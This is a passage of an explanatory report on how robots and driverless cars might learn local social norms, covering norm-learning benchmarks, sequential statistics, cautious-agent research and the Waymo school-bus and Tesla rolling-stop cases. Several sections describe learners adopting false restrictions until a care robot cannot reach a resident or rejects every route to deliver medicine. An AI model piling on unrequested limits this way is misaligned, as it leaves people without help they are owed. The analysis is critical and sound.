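Like Oldenburg and Tan's learner, these models added false norms to the real ones. A care robot that kept adding off-limits areas might eventually be unable to reach a resident who needed help.

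### Training the missing skill

Li and colleagues also tried to improve a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, by fine-tuning it (training it further on a narrower task). They used 33 of the norms for training and kept 17 for the test. In three kinds of exercise, the model had to pick the norm from a list after reading a record of events, choose a permitted action, or judge whether another agent's next move would break the norm.

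The model improved at every exercise. Its accuracy at judging other agents' moves rose from 53 percent, little better than guessing, to 80 percent. But when it had practised only this exercise, its joint success was still zero when it went back to learning norms in the café. Practising judgments and actions together gave the best result, a joint success rate of 13.7 percent (seven of 51 episodes).

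Even after training, the model hardly changed its beliefs when it saw how other agents behaved or what they were punished for. It had apparently learned to judge a neighbour's move when a question required it, but not unprompted. Asking the newcomer at every step whether its neighbours' latest moves fit its belief might help, much as the extra component helped Wynn and colleagues' newcomers.

A model with four billion parameters is small, and larger ones may gain more from the same exercises. The leading models in the benchmark also have successors. Li and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, for example, while Vaid's study used Opus 5.5. Newer models may well score higher than 55.3 percent.

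Another option is to combine a language model with a Bayesian learner. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that language models could make it practical to learn explicit rules at a larger scale. The language model could propose candidate norms, including ones no designer had thought to list, and the Bayesian learner could update their probabilities after every observation. The combined system could still propose a mistaken rule, such as keeping six squares away from other groups, but its confidence in the rule would fall each time somebody broke it without being sanctioned.

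## How fast adaptation can be

A learner can't learn a norm faster than the people around it supply evidence, and it learns more slowly if it wastes some of that evidence. Sequential testing, a branch of statistics that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, gives a limit on how soon any learner can tell a norm from a mere regularity in behavior.

### The basic limit

The limit is easiest to derive with *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds, because evidence then adds up instead of multiplying. Each time the learner watches someone, it adds

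ln [P(what the person did, if the norm exists) / P(what the person did, if it does not)]

Suppose a share *p* of people comply when the norm exists, and a share *q* would act that way without it. If the norm exists, each observation adds on average

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

This average is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, the KL in Yu and colleagues' formula. It is zero when p and q are equal.

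The learner stops when its log-odds have risen by some required amount L. Wald showed that the average total at that point equals the average number of observations multiplied by D. Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, proves a general version of this identity, which holds even though the learner uses the evidence itself to decide when to stop. Dividing by D gives

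average number of observations ≈ L / D

The result is approximate because the last observation usually takes the total slightly past L. *Wald-Kernel* (2015) explains that the standard calculation assumes each observation is small compared with L.

Suppose a robot starts with odds of 1:99 that a norm exists and must reach odds of 99:1 before relying on it. L is then 2 ln 99, or 9.19. The table shows how long the robot takes to reach those odds for three norms.

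| Comply under the norm | Would act that way anyway | Information per observation (D) | Average observations needed | Fewest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 0.495 | 19 | 15 |
| 95% | 90% | 0.0167 | 550 | 170 |
| 92% | 90% | 0.0024 | 3,900 | 419 |

In the first row, each person who complies nearly doubles the odds, and each violator divides them by ten. In the second, each person who complies raises the odds by less than 6 percent, so even with no violations, 170 people would have to comply.

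Norms that rarely change what people do are therefore slow to detect. Missing one often does little harm, since a newcomer with ordinary goals would usually comply by accident. But if a rare violation is dangerous, the robot may need to know the norm long before it has watched 550 people.

Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* adds up the evidence until the total crosses an upper or lower limit, then accepts the corresponding hypothesis. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) report in *Beyond boundaries* that Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that this test needs the fewest observations on average of any test whose error rates are no higher. The proof assumes that the observations are independent and follow the same probabilities throughout.

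The calculation also assumes that the robot knows what people would do without the norm. If it knows only that between 50 and 90 percent would do the same anyway, it also has to rule out the 90 percent explanation, which takes roughly 550 observations instead of 19. *Beyond First-order Asymptotics in Sequential Mean Testing* (2026) describes a similar rule for tests that make few assumptions about the data, where the divergence from the closest rival explanation determines how quickly the test can reach a conclusion.

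### Theory and measured speeds

In the television example, with its one-point penalty, ten detours in a row would raise the probability of the rule from 5 percent to 95. But such a run is very unlikely, because only half of the people go round even when the rule is in force. According to the formula, it takes about 50 people on average to reach 95 percent. With a three-point penalty, it takes seven or eight.

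Oldenburg and Tan's learner found more than half of the village's five norms within 150 steps. To learn a norm in that time, it must have received about 0.04 units of information about that norm per step. This is less than a tenth of the figure in the table's first row, even though the learner was watching three agents at once. Most steps probably had no bearing on any particular norm.

Yu and colleagues' method could identify a goal from one demonstration. This is consistent with the limit on adaptation speed, because a demonstration is a sequence of actions, each of which adds evidence.

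The formula gives the shortest average wait for a learner that uses every observation correctly. The language models in NormGym did not do this, and they fell well short of the limit. Their beliefs levelled off after about 50 steps.

### Observers who are not independent

Twenty drivers in one queue don't provide 20 independent observations, because each may copy the car in front. Statisticians often correct for this with an *effective sample size*:

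n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Here n is the number of people in the group and r is the correlation between any two of them, from 0 if they act independently to 1 if they always act alike. With r at 0.3, a queue of 20 drivers gives about as much information as three independent observations. As the queue gets longer, that number approaches a limit of 1/r, or about 3.3.

Supplying the 19 observations in the first row of the table would therefore take seven such queues (140 drivers) or nine queues of five (45 drivers).

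An incident in Austin, Texas, shows how bystanders can mislead when their behavior is correlated. On January 12, 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it, and a fourth passed in the opposite direction. The taxi then drove past the bus, and so did the car behind it.

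If a learner had watched all five human drivers, used the probabilities in the table's first row, and treated the five violations as independent, it would have divided the odds of a norm by 100,000. With r at 0.5, the five count as about 1.7 violations and divide the odds by 46. The last driver arguably should not count at all, because that driver followed the taxi. Texas law requires drivers to stop, but Austin's school district has reported thousands of these violations in a school year, most of them by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet.

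Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, note that real driving data often violate the assumption of independent, identically distributed observations. *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026) points out that Wald's test is then no longer optimal in general. Bartroff and Tartakovsky cite a result showing that the test is still close to optimal when the permitted error rates are very small, provided the average information per observation converges to a fixed value. But the learner has to model the dependence correctly, because it will become certain too early if it ignores it.

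### Rare situations and changing norms

The formula gives the number of observations a newcomer needs, but the time it takes to collect them depends on how often the situation occurs. If a car meets a stopped school bus twice a week and sees one other driver react each time, 19 observations take almost ten weeks. Collecting 550 would take more than five years, and the norm could change in the meantime.

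A learner that assumes norms are permanent is slow to notice when one changes. Suppose it has watched 500 people in a town where 95 percent comply, and its log-odds that the norm exists have risen to about 243. The town then drops the norm, and compliance falls to 50 percent. Each new observation lowers the log-odds by 0.83 on average, so the learner would have to watch about 290 more people before its estimate fell to even odds.

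Methods for *change detection* avoid this by limiting how much old evidence can accumulate. The best known is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". After each observation, it updates a score W:

W ← max(0, W + ln [P(observation after a change) / P(observation before it)])

While nothing has changed, the second term is negative on average, so W stays near zero. After a change, W tends to rise, and the learner raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold.

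Lowering the threshold makes detection faster but causes more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with noisy data whose average shifts slightly after 500 samples. CUSUM detects the shift 60 samples later with a threshold of 2, but would have raised a false alarm at sample 112 with a threshold of 1.

The statistician Gary Lorden showed that no method can escape this trade-off. If α is the rate of false alarms per observation, and α is small, the delay is at least about

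ln(1/α) / D

where D now compares behaviour after the change with behaviour before it. CUSUM comes close to this bound. If the learner accepts one false alarm in 10,000 observations, it would notice the lost norm after about 11 people instead of 290. Accepting one false alarm in 100 would halve the delay, so in this case saving five or six observations makes false alarms a hundred times as common.

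False alarms also add up across norms. A learner that monitored 68 candidate norms, as many as in Oldenburg and Tan's village, would raise a false alarm about every 150 observations even at the stricter setting, if each observation were relevant to every norm. The detection delay also depends on how much behavior changes. If a new norm raised the share of people acting a certain way from 90 to 95 percent, the learner would need about 550 observations to detect the change. It could not keep up with a norm that changed more often than that.

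### When the right rule is missing

More evidence may not help if the list of candidate norms is too narrow. Suppose people in the care home may cross in front of the television except during the news, but the robot considers only two possibilities, a permanent ban and no rule. The news is on a third of the time, and 95 percent of people go round while it is on. Half go round at other times, so 65 percent do overall.

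The observed rate is closer to the 50 percent expected with no rule than to the 95 percent expected under a permanent ban. Each observation lowers the log-odds of the ban by 0.39 on average, so after 20 people the robot's odds favoring "no rule" over the ban have grown more than 2,000-fold. Watching longer makes the robot more confident that it may walk through during the news.

The robot could catch this error by checking how well its leading explanation predicts what people do. If 65 out of 100 people go round when that explanation predicted 50, the difference is unlikely to be chance, and the robot should look for another rule or ask someone. Comparing the candidate explanations only with one another would never reveal the error.

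### Shortening the wait

A good prior reduces L, and a bad one increases it. A robot that starts with even odds needs only half as much evidence to reach 99:1, so the 19 observations fall to about nine and the 550 to about 275. A car that starts with odds of 1:9,999, because nobody in its last city followed the norm, would need about nine observations more than the 19 and 276 more than the 550.

A robot learns more from each observation when people punish violations. Suppose 95 percent of people comply with a norm and 90 percent would act the same way without it. If observers punished violations as reliably as in Cranefield and colleagues' simulation, a robot would need to observe 40 to 50 people instead of 550. If drivers instead honk at a violation 20 percent of the time under the norm, and at the same move 5 percent of the time without it, the robot still needs to observe about 390 people,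 because violations are rare and most draw no honk.

Asking people can be much quicker. If each person answered independently and was right 95 percent of the time, the robot would need to ask only four or five of them to move from odds of 1:99 to 99:1. But a single answer can be wrong. In the Austin incident, the taxi stopped correctly, then asked a remote human assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. According to the NTSB, the assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out.

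A fleet can also pool what its cars see. In a 2023 blog post, Waymo said each of its cars encountered an active emergency vehicle about once every 100 miles, or hundreds of times a day across the whole fleet. If each encounter yields one useful observation, a single car would need to drive 55,000 miles to collect 550, while the fleet could collect them within a few days.

Pooling observations across a fleet helps most with norms that hold wherever the fleet operates. In the "Pittsburgh left", drivers let the first oncoming car turn left before they go when the light turns green. Cars in Phoenix can't supply evidence about this custom, and combining their data with Pittsburgh's could hide it. A norm that applies at only one junction can be learned only from cars that pass through it.

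### From a lesson to a tested update

A fleet may collect enough evidence in days but take weeks to act on it. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* that developers usually find failures after they happen and periodically retrain the driving system offline. Their alternative hands control to an expert when the predicted danger is too high and learns from what the expert does.

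Waymo's school bus problem shows how long the usual process can take. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, gives the dates for one fix:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo broadly deploys a software release dated August 20 |
| September 22 | First known case of a car driving on before a school bus retracts its stop arm |
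| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such cases and find the cause |
| October 30 | A safety committee approves an urgent update outside the normal schedule |
| November 5–17 | After validation, Waymo installs the update in stages |

The first cars received the update 44 days after the first known case, and the last after 56 days. During that time, police or school authorities issued at least 12 related citations. The earlier release had caused the fault by changing how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. Cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software determined that they were blocking the bus. Skipping validation would have saved time but made another such mistake more likely.

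The update did not end the violations. In a letter in NHTSA's files, the Austin school district counts five more after Waymo wrote on November 5 that updates were in place, although some of those cars may not yet have been updated. Audacy reports another on March 25, 2026, six months after the first known case. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the update was complete. According to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026), Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March.

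A school official quoted by The Texas Tribune (2026) contrasted Waymo's taxis with human drivers, who tend not to reoffend after a ticket, and said "The Waymos were not learning". A ticket is strong evidence of a norm, and a person can act on it the same day. Waymo's cars changed only after engineers had found the cause, written new software and tested it. The rule was also a published law, so the delay was not caused by a need to collect more observations.

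New international rules also require testing before deployment. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, including a shared method of validating them. One of them, draft Regulation 185, must still pass a six-month period in which countries can block it, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026). That period can't end before late January 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a parallel regulation, which calls for virtual, track and road tests, a documented safety case and monitoring after deployment.

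These requirements do not settle how to treat a car that keeps learning on the road. If every software change needed a new approval, the car could not adapt on the spot. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed regulating AI in vehicles through manufacturers' processes, such as those for controlling changes and monitoring cars. GlobalAutoRegs notes that model updates would then not need re-approval.

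Manufacturers could also test several ways of driving before deployment and let the car choose among them. The car might have one routine that yields to the first left-turning driver and another that doesn't, and switch after 19 convincing observations without a software update. Engineers would also have to test the switching rule, including what happens when it picks the wrong routine. The car would still need an update to follow a custom that nobody had anticipated.

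## What to do before the norm is known

A car that needs 19 convincing observations before it changes its routine still has to drive through junctions while it collects them, and its safe default is how it behaves during that time. Ideally, the default would be acceptable under every norm that is still plausible given what the car has observed, and easy to reverse if a guess turned out to be wrong. None of the obvious defaults meets both conditions everywhere.

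### Five possible defaults

One default is to *obey the written law*. Engineers can build and test this default before deployment, and an operator can defend it to a regulator. But a care robot has no statute to follow, and a car that follows the law may depend on other drivers doing the same. ABA Journal's *How will driverless vehicles resolve right-of-way issues?* describes a 2009 test in which Google's self-driving car got stuck at a four-way stop because it kept waiting for other drivers to stop fully, and they didn't. John Lee, an engineering professor quoted there, notes that drivers agree in the moment who goes first. They usually do this by eye contact, which a driverless car can't make.

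Until a robot or vehicle knows the local norm, it can obey the strictest one that is still plausible. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a similar formal approach, in which an agent keeps a set of possible evaluations without averaging over them and chooses the policy with the best worst-case value across that set. The approach is meant for cases where all of the agent's models may be wrong or where its surroundings react to what it does, and a newcomer faces both. But the robot or vehicle needs a way to tell which norm is strictest, and some norms can't be ranked.

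A robot that doesn't yet know the norm could try to disturb others as little as possible. A care robot, for example, could keep to the edge of the room and give way to everyone. But to do this well, it would have to know what people find disturbing, which is part of what it has yet to learn. On the road, other drivers may also take advantage of a cautious vehicle. ABA Journal describes an insurance company's safety expert driving a new Volvo whose cruise control kept a safe distance from the car ahead. In heavy traffic, several drivers cut into the gap.

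A robot or vehicle that stops when it doesn't know the norm can get in people's way, as Google's car did. A robot that freezes in a doorway blocks a resident with a walking frame, and one passenger described spending 50 minutes stuck behind a cluster of stopped Waymos. Such halts may become more common as fleets grow. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars, now in 15 US cities, keep meeting situations they have no script for. Stopping was right at the police traffic break on Interstate 280, but only because everyone else had stopped too.

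A robot that doesn't yet know the norm can ask. In a care home, somebody who knows the answer is usually nearby, but a driverless car has to call a remote assistant, who may be slow or wrong.

Google responded by working on a car that would inch forward at a four-way stop and look for an opening. Inching forward shows other drivers that the car is ready to go, and the car can judge from their reactions whether they will let it. If they don't, it can stop again after half a metre. Small, reversible steps like this are often a better default than standing still, except where moving half a metre could hurt someone.

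### When a possible norm is worth obeying

The choice among these defaults depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that a norm exists, V the cost of violating it if it does, and C the cost of complying. The agent should comply as long as

p × V > C

or, equivalently, as long as p is greater than C/V. Oldenburg and Tan build the same idea into their agents' rewards. They subtract a cost for each norm an agent breaks, weighted by how strongly the agent believes in that norm.

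Suppose the care robot's detour around the television takes six seconds, and its designers consider breaking a rule against walking in front of the residents as bad as a minute's delay. The robot should then take the detour if the probability that the rule exists is above 10 percent. The table uses the probabilities calculated earlier for a one-point penalty.

| Detours seen | Probability of the rule | Expected cost of crossing | Cost of going round | Decision |
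|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3 seconds | 6 seconds | Cross |
| 1 | 9% | 5 seconds | 6 seconds | Cross |
| 2 | 15% | 9 seconds | 6 seconds | Go round |
| 3 | 25% | 15 seconds | 6 seconds | Go round |

The robot changes its behaviour after two observations, when its estimated probability that the rule exists is still below 50%. A robot can therefore act on a possible norm with far less evidence than it needs to conclude that the norm exists.

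For dangerous violations, the threshold is much lower. If waiting behind a stopped school bus takes 20 seconds, and driving past when the car must stop is treated as being as bad as a 200,000-second delay, the car should wait unless the chance that it must stop is below one in 10,000. Suppose the taxi in Austin had been 90 percent sure that it was facing a school bus with active signals, and that remote assistants are right 95 percent of the time. The assistant's "No" would have lowered the probability to 32 percent, which is still thousands of times the threshold. By this rule, the taxi should have stayed where it was and asked again.

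C varies with the situation. If the bus has broken down and the car would have to wait an hour, the threshold rises to 1.8 percent. C should also include the delay to everyone behind the car, or the rule will make the car stop too often.

### Many unlikely norms, and norms that conflict

An agent can't ignore every unlikely norm. Oldenburg and Tan's learner starts with 68 candidate norms, each with a 5 percent chance of existing. If these were independent, the chance that at least one exists would be 97 percent.

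Obeying every possible norm can bring an agent to a halt. Suppose a robot can take any of five routes to a resident who needs medicine, and each has a 5 percent chance of being off limits. A violation counts as 200 seconds of delay, and switching to another route takes six seconds. The expected penalty for taking any route is 5 percent of 200, or ten seconds, which is more than the six seconds needed to switch. A robot that makes this comparison for one norm at a time will therefore reject all five routes and never deliver the medicine.

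The six-second figure is wrong here because it applies only when another route remains open. The robot should instead compare whole plans, adding each plan's ordinary drawbacks to the p × V of every norm it might break. If failing to deliver the medicine counts as 600 seconds, any of the five routes is far better than standing still.

Comparing whole plans also helps when two candidate norms conflict. Suppose a car new to Pittsburgh estimates a 30 percent chance that it should let the first oncoming driver turn left, and a 70 percent chance that everyone expects it to go at once. Neither norm is stricter. If the penalty is 40 points for setting off in front of a turning car and 5 for hesitating for no reason, going has an expected penalty of 12 and waiting 3.5. The car should wait unless the probability of the left-turn custom is below about 11 percent. It might do better by creeping forward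 and watching whether the other driver starts to turn.

### Thresholding and sampling

Weighing every plan against every possible set of norms takes a lot of computation. Oldenburg and Tan consider two shortcuts. With *thresholding*, the agent obeys each norm whose probability is above a fixed level and ignores the rest. With *sampling*, it regularly draws a new set of norms to obey, favouring the more likely ones. Their three learners used sampling when left on their own.

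Thresholding makes behaviour steady, and Oldenburg and Tan suggest it for cases where violations are serious. But a threshold of 95 percent agrees with the compliance rule only if violating a norm is about 5 percent worse than obeying it. At that threshold, the television robot would keep crossing in front of people until it had seen ten people in a row go round. Giving each norm its own threshold of C/V would avoid this.

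A thresholding agent may also never discover that a norm it obeys doesn't exist, unless it sees people break the norm without consequences. An agent that samples can find out by exploring, because it sometimes ignores the norm. If a robot gives the television rule a probability of 80 percent and crosses the room 100 times a week, sampling afresh each time, it will ignore the rule about 20 times. If the rule exists, somebody will probably complain, and the robot will learn quickly, much as the language models in NormGym learned most from their own violations.

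When a robot learns a norm by sampling, its mistakes affect residents who never agreed to take part in an experiment. Sampling is easier to defend when a mistake causes only brief annoyance, or when staff can test the robot in an empty room.

Drawing norms at random according to the agent's confidence in them also suits prohibitions better than duties, because a new draw can make an agent abandon a duty halfway, as in Oldenburg and Tan's village. If a duty spanned two draws, an agent that was 80 percent sure of it would finish it only 64 percent of the time. Keeping a duty in force until the agent finishes it would solve the problem.

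### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Much of the formal work on caution concerns an agent that is unsure what its designers want. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on grass and dirt and never thinks of lava. When the robot meets lava, its reward function gives the lava an arbitrary score, and the robot may drive into it.

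They treat the reward Alice wrote as evidence of what she wants, not as a definition of it. A candidate for her true reward is more probable if a robot following the written one would have scored well by it in the places she had in mind. Since those places contained no lava, candidates that penalise lava fit as well as candidates that don't. The robot draws a sample of candidates w_i and picks the route ξ with the best worst case:

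maximise over ξ: min_i w_i·φ(ξ)

Here φ(ξ) lists the route's features, such as how much grass it crosses. Some candidates give lava a very low score, so the robot avoids it.

In simulated maps where about 5 percent of the squares were lava, this robot entered lava much less often than one that followed the written reward literally. It could do so even without a lava detector, using 50 raw measurements per square. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into target, grass or dirt, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

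The safe default in this method depends on the reference point for the worst-case score, which is a behaviour that counts as zero under every candidate reward. If staying at the starting point counts as zero, a very unsure robot tends to stay put. If the average behaviour from training counts as zero, it tries to repeat that behaviour. The second choice worked best in these tests, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect this to depend on the situation. For a car in a new city, staying put could mean blocking a lane, and repeating its training behaviour could mean following the last city's customs.

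The robot also avoids good surprises, and would go around a giant pot of gold as readily as it would lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore propose using its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) builds on their method and describes several ways to compute a cautious policy, such as taking the worst case for each state or for the whole route.

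### Deferring to a mentor

An agent that always plans for the worst may never try anything new. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) therefore give their agent a *mentor*, a person or policy known to be safe that can choose an action for it.

The agent ranks its explanations of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a chosen share β of the total probability. It then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst explanation it has kept. Suppose the care robot assigns a 60 percent probability to there being no rule, 25 percent to a ban on crossing in front of the television, and 10 percent to a ban on crossing the whole middle of the room. With β at 0.5, it considers only the first possibility and crosses freely. At 0.8 it also considers the television ban, and at 0.9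 it adds the wider ban.

Unlike the compliance rule, this method ignores the probabilities of norms within the set, so a ban that is 25 percent likely counts as much as a certain one. It gives no weight to a norm outside the set, however harmful a violation would be, so β must be very high where a mistake could be a disaster.

To decide whether to defer, the agent samples one model of the world and one of the mentor, and uses them to estimate how much reward the mentor would get. It defers if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

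Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if nobody has told it that the event is bad. This is because the agent's possible models of the world always include one that matches the real world except that all reward ends once the event occurs. No observation before the event can rule out that model, so if β is high enough, the agent either does something else or defers to the mentor.

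The proofs assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among the possibilities the agent considers. The performance guarantee holds only in the long run, and computing the agent's decisions is infeasible except in very simple worlds. The safety guarantee is also limited for norms because it covers only the first occurrence of an event. Once the agent's experience includes somebody rolling through a stop sign, the guarantee no longer rules out the agent doing the same.

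*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) addresses some of these problems with an imitator that deliberately underestimates how likely its demonstrator is to take each action, and asks for help the rest of the time. For example, if it estimates at least a 50 percent chance that the demonstrator would wait and at least a 30 percent chance that they would go, it asks for help 20 percent of the time.

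Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* why an imitator that never asks is a weak safeguard. Developers often keep an agent close to a model that predicts what trusted people would do. In an unfamiliar situation, the model can't rule out actions those people would never take, so an agent kept close to it can still take them. More data helps very slowly because new kinds of situation keep arising, as developers of self-driving cars have found. Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the agent close to the imitator that asks, but this is also impractical to compute.

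*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) bounds how often a related agent needs its mentor. The agent calls the mentor for safety reasons only a constant number of times, and it explores under the mentor's control for at most about T^(2/3) log T of its first T steps. Ignoring a constant factor, that limit is 14 percent of the first million steps and 2 percent of the first billion.

Any working version will have to approximate these ideal agents. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) gives conditions under which an approximate agent would still make the same decisions about deferring. It also gives a counterexample in which preserving those decisions does not guarantee avoiding a particular event. Checking that a robot asks at the right moments is therefore not enough to show it is safe.

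### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

Another approach avoids Bayesian calculation: the agent asks a mentor for help when nothing in its experience resembles what it sees. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), each step's score is the chance of avoiding irreparable harm at that step, and the product of the scores is the chance of avoiding it altogether. The agent never sees the scores and learns only from the mentor's answers.

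The first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor questions less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small groups, each with its own correct action, so that learning the correct action for one group doesn't help the agent with the others. A care home would be like this if every chair had its own unrelated rule.

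The agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn, and if similar situations call for similar actions. The second condition is

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

where μ is the chance of avoiding harm, π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and L is a constant. In other words, using the mentor's answer for a nearby situation x′ costs little. The agent normally follows what it has learned, but asks if it has no earlier answer recommending the same action in a similar enough situation. As the time it has to work in grows, its total extra risk compared with the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks.

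This guarantee is worth little if the mentor is careless. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that applications without a reliably safe mentor may be better avoided. The remote assistant in Austin shows how hard it is for an operator to be that reliable.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to do their job well. The number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of features that describe a situation. Over a million steps, again ignoring constants, an agent would ask about 3 percent of the time with one feature and 53 percent of the time with ten. Describing a busy junction takes far more than ten features. Starting with recorded data would reduce the number of questions, but Plaut and colleagues state that the algorithm isn't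 ready for practical use.

The agent must also measure similarity perfectly. This would be hard for a robot in a home where people may cross in front of the television except during the news. The room looks almost the same to its camera whatever is on, so the robot would not ask whether it may cross.

Sometimes a robot has nobody to ask about a norm. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that can either act or abstain. Acting can gain at most one point but can lose any amount. They show that an agent which always acts on its first step, however strange the situation, can have an infinite expected loss. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can explore safely, so the agent can only keep abstaining. Their algorithm acts only when the situation is fairly familiar and the evidence doesn't already show that acting is harmful.

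The model assumes that abstaining is always safe and teaches the agent nothing. Both assumptions are wrong for a robot or vehicle that is new to the people around it. A car that stops in a traffic lane blocks other traffic, and a robot parked at the edge of a room learns by watching people walk by. A good place to wait is therefore one where the agent can see people without blocking them.

### Quick to tighten, slow to loosen

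Liaw and Plaut cap the gains but not the losses because a single action can be catastrophic but rarely brings an enormous benefit. The same imbalance supports adopting stricter local norms quickly and laxer ones only on strong evidence. Near a playground, a new car would slow down after seeing a few drivers keep well below the speed limit, but it would need much more evidence before considering whether to join drivers going well above it.

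The compliance rule already produces this asymmetry when violations are serious. If violating a norm is 20 times as bad as complying with it, the agent should adopt the norm at a probability of 5 percent and drop it only when more than 95 percent sure that no such norm exists. The policy is therefore most useful as a rule of thumb when nobody can estimate how bad violating or complying would be.

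One objection is that "stricter" often has no clear meaning. Keeping left is no stricter than keeping right, and in the Pittsburgh left, either waiting or going could break a norm. In a coordination problem, the cautious choice is whatever the others expect, and the policy doesn't help the agent find out what they expect.

A more serious problem is that false restrictions pile up. If a norm doesn't exist and the learner's probabilities are accurate, the chance that the evidence will ever multiply the norm's odds by *k* is at most 1/k, a result that Cohen and Hutter also use in their proof. Suppose an agent considers 68 non-existent norms at 1 percent each and adopts any that reach 5 percent. Each norm's odds need to rise only 5.2-fold, so the agent could adopt as many as 13 of them on average. With a threshold of 95 percent, the average would be below 0.04. Learners like Oldenburg and Tan's,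 which over-learned norms even at 95 percent, would probably adopt more.

A robot that readily adopts restrictions can also harm the people it serves. If staff discourage one group of residents from using the lounge, the robot may stop bringing them drinks there. A few people could train it to avoid a corridor by scolding it whenever it came near.

An agent could limit these problems by treating quickly adopted norms as provisional. It would drop each one after a while unless new evidence supported it, and it would ask people about the ones that hinder it most. A nurse could rule out a dozen nonexistent norms in a few minutes.

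## Vehicles that copied local driving habits, and how regulators answered

Tesla and Waymo have both deployed cars that bend traffic rules on public roads much as human drivers do. Their developers chose this conduct or trained it into the software before release. These cases show what happens when machines follow local habits, but they are not evidence that any machine learned those habits on the road. A system that kept learning from traffic on the same streets after release would sometimes have adopted the same conduct and sometimes the opposite.

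### Tesla's rolling stop

On October 20, 2020, Tesla sent an update to a limited group of customers testing Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted, the update let cars roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour (about 9 km/h). The driver first had to switch the function on. The car would then roll through only if every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less, the view was clear enough, and the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise, it stopped fully.

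Tesla met NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, on January 10 and 19, 2022, to discuss the function, and decided the next day to recall 53,822 vehicles. Owners didn't have to visit a garage, because Tesla planned to disable the function with another update in early February.

Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries when it recalled the function after 15 months of use. This is weak evidence that the function was safe, because the report doesn't include the number of times cars rolled through a stop. The only risk listed in the report is that entering such a junction without stopping may make a collision more likely.

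An online learner at Berkeley's quiet stop signs would have detected the habit of rolling through within minutes. Suppose its model put the chance of a full stop at 95 percent if a norm required one, and 50 percent otherwise. Only 14 percent of the drivers Feest observed there stopped fully. Five drivers from that group would, on average, reduce the learner's odds that the norm exists by a factor of more than 10,000. It would then assign a probability near 1 to the claim that locals permit rolling, which the counts alone can't establish.

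The learner might also have learned some of Tesla's conditions. Most Berkeley drivers who met cross traffic did stop, so it could have learned to roll only when the junction was clear. It would not necessarily have learned the conditions about visibility and speed limits, because a learner that copies local drivers will roll through a blind junction if they do. Tesla's engineers could add those conditions because they were designing a function rather than copying drivers.

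### Faster driving profiles in the United States

Before version 14, Tesla’s FSD let drivers set how far the car could exceed the speed limit. Electrek reports that version 14, released in October 2025, replaced this setting with five fixed profiles called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. Sloth stays below the limit. Magid reports in *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed* trying every profile except Mad Max and worrying about danger or a speeding ticket in two of the four.

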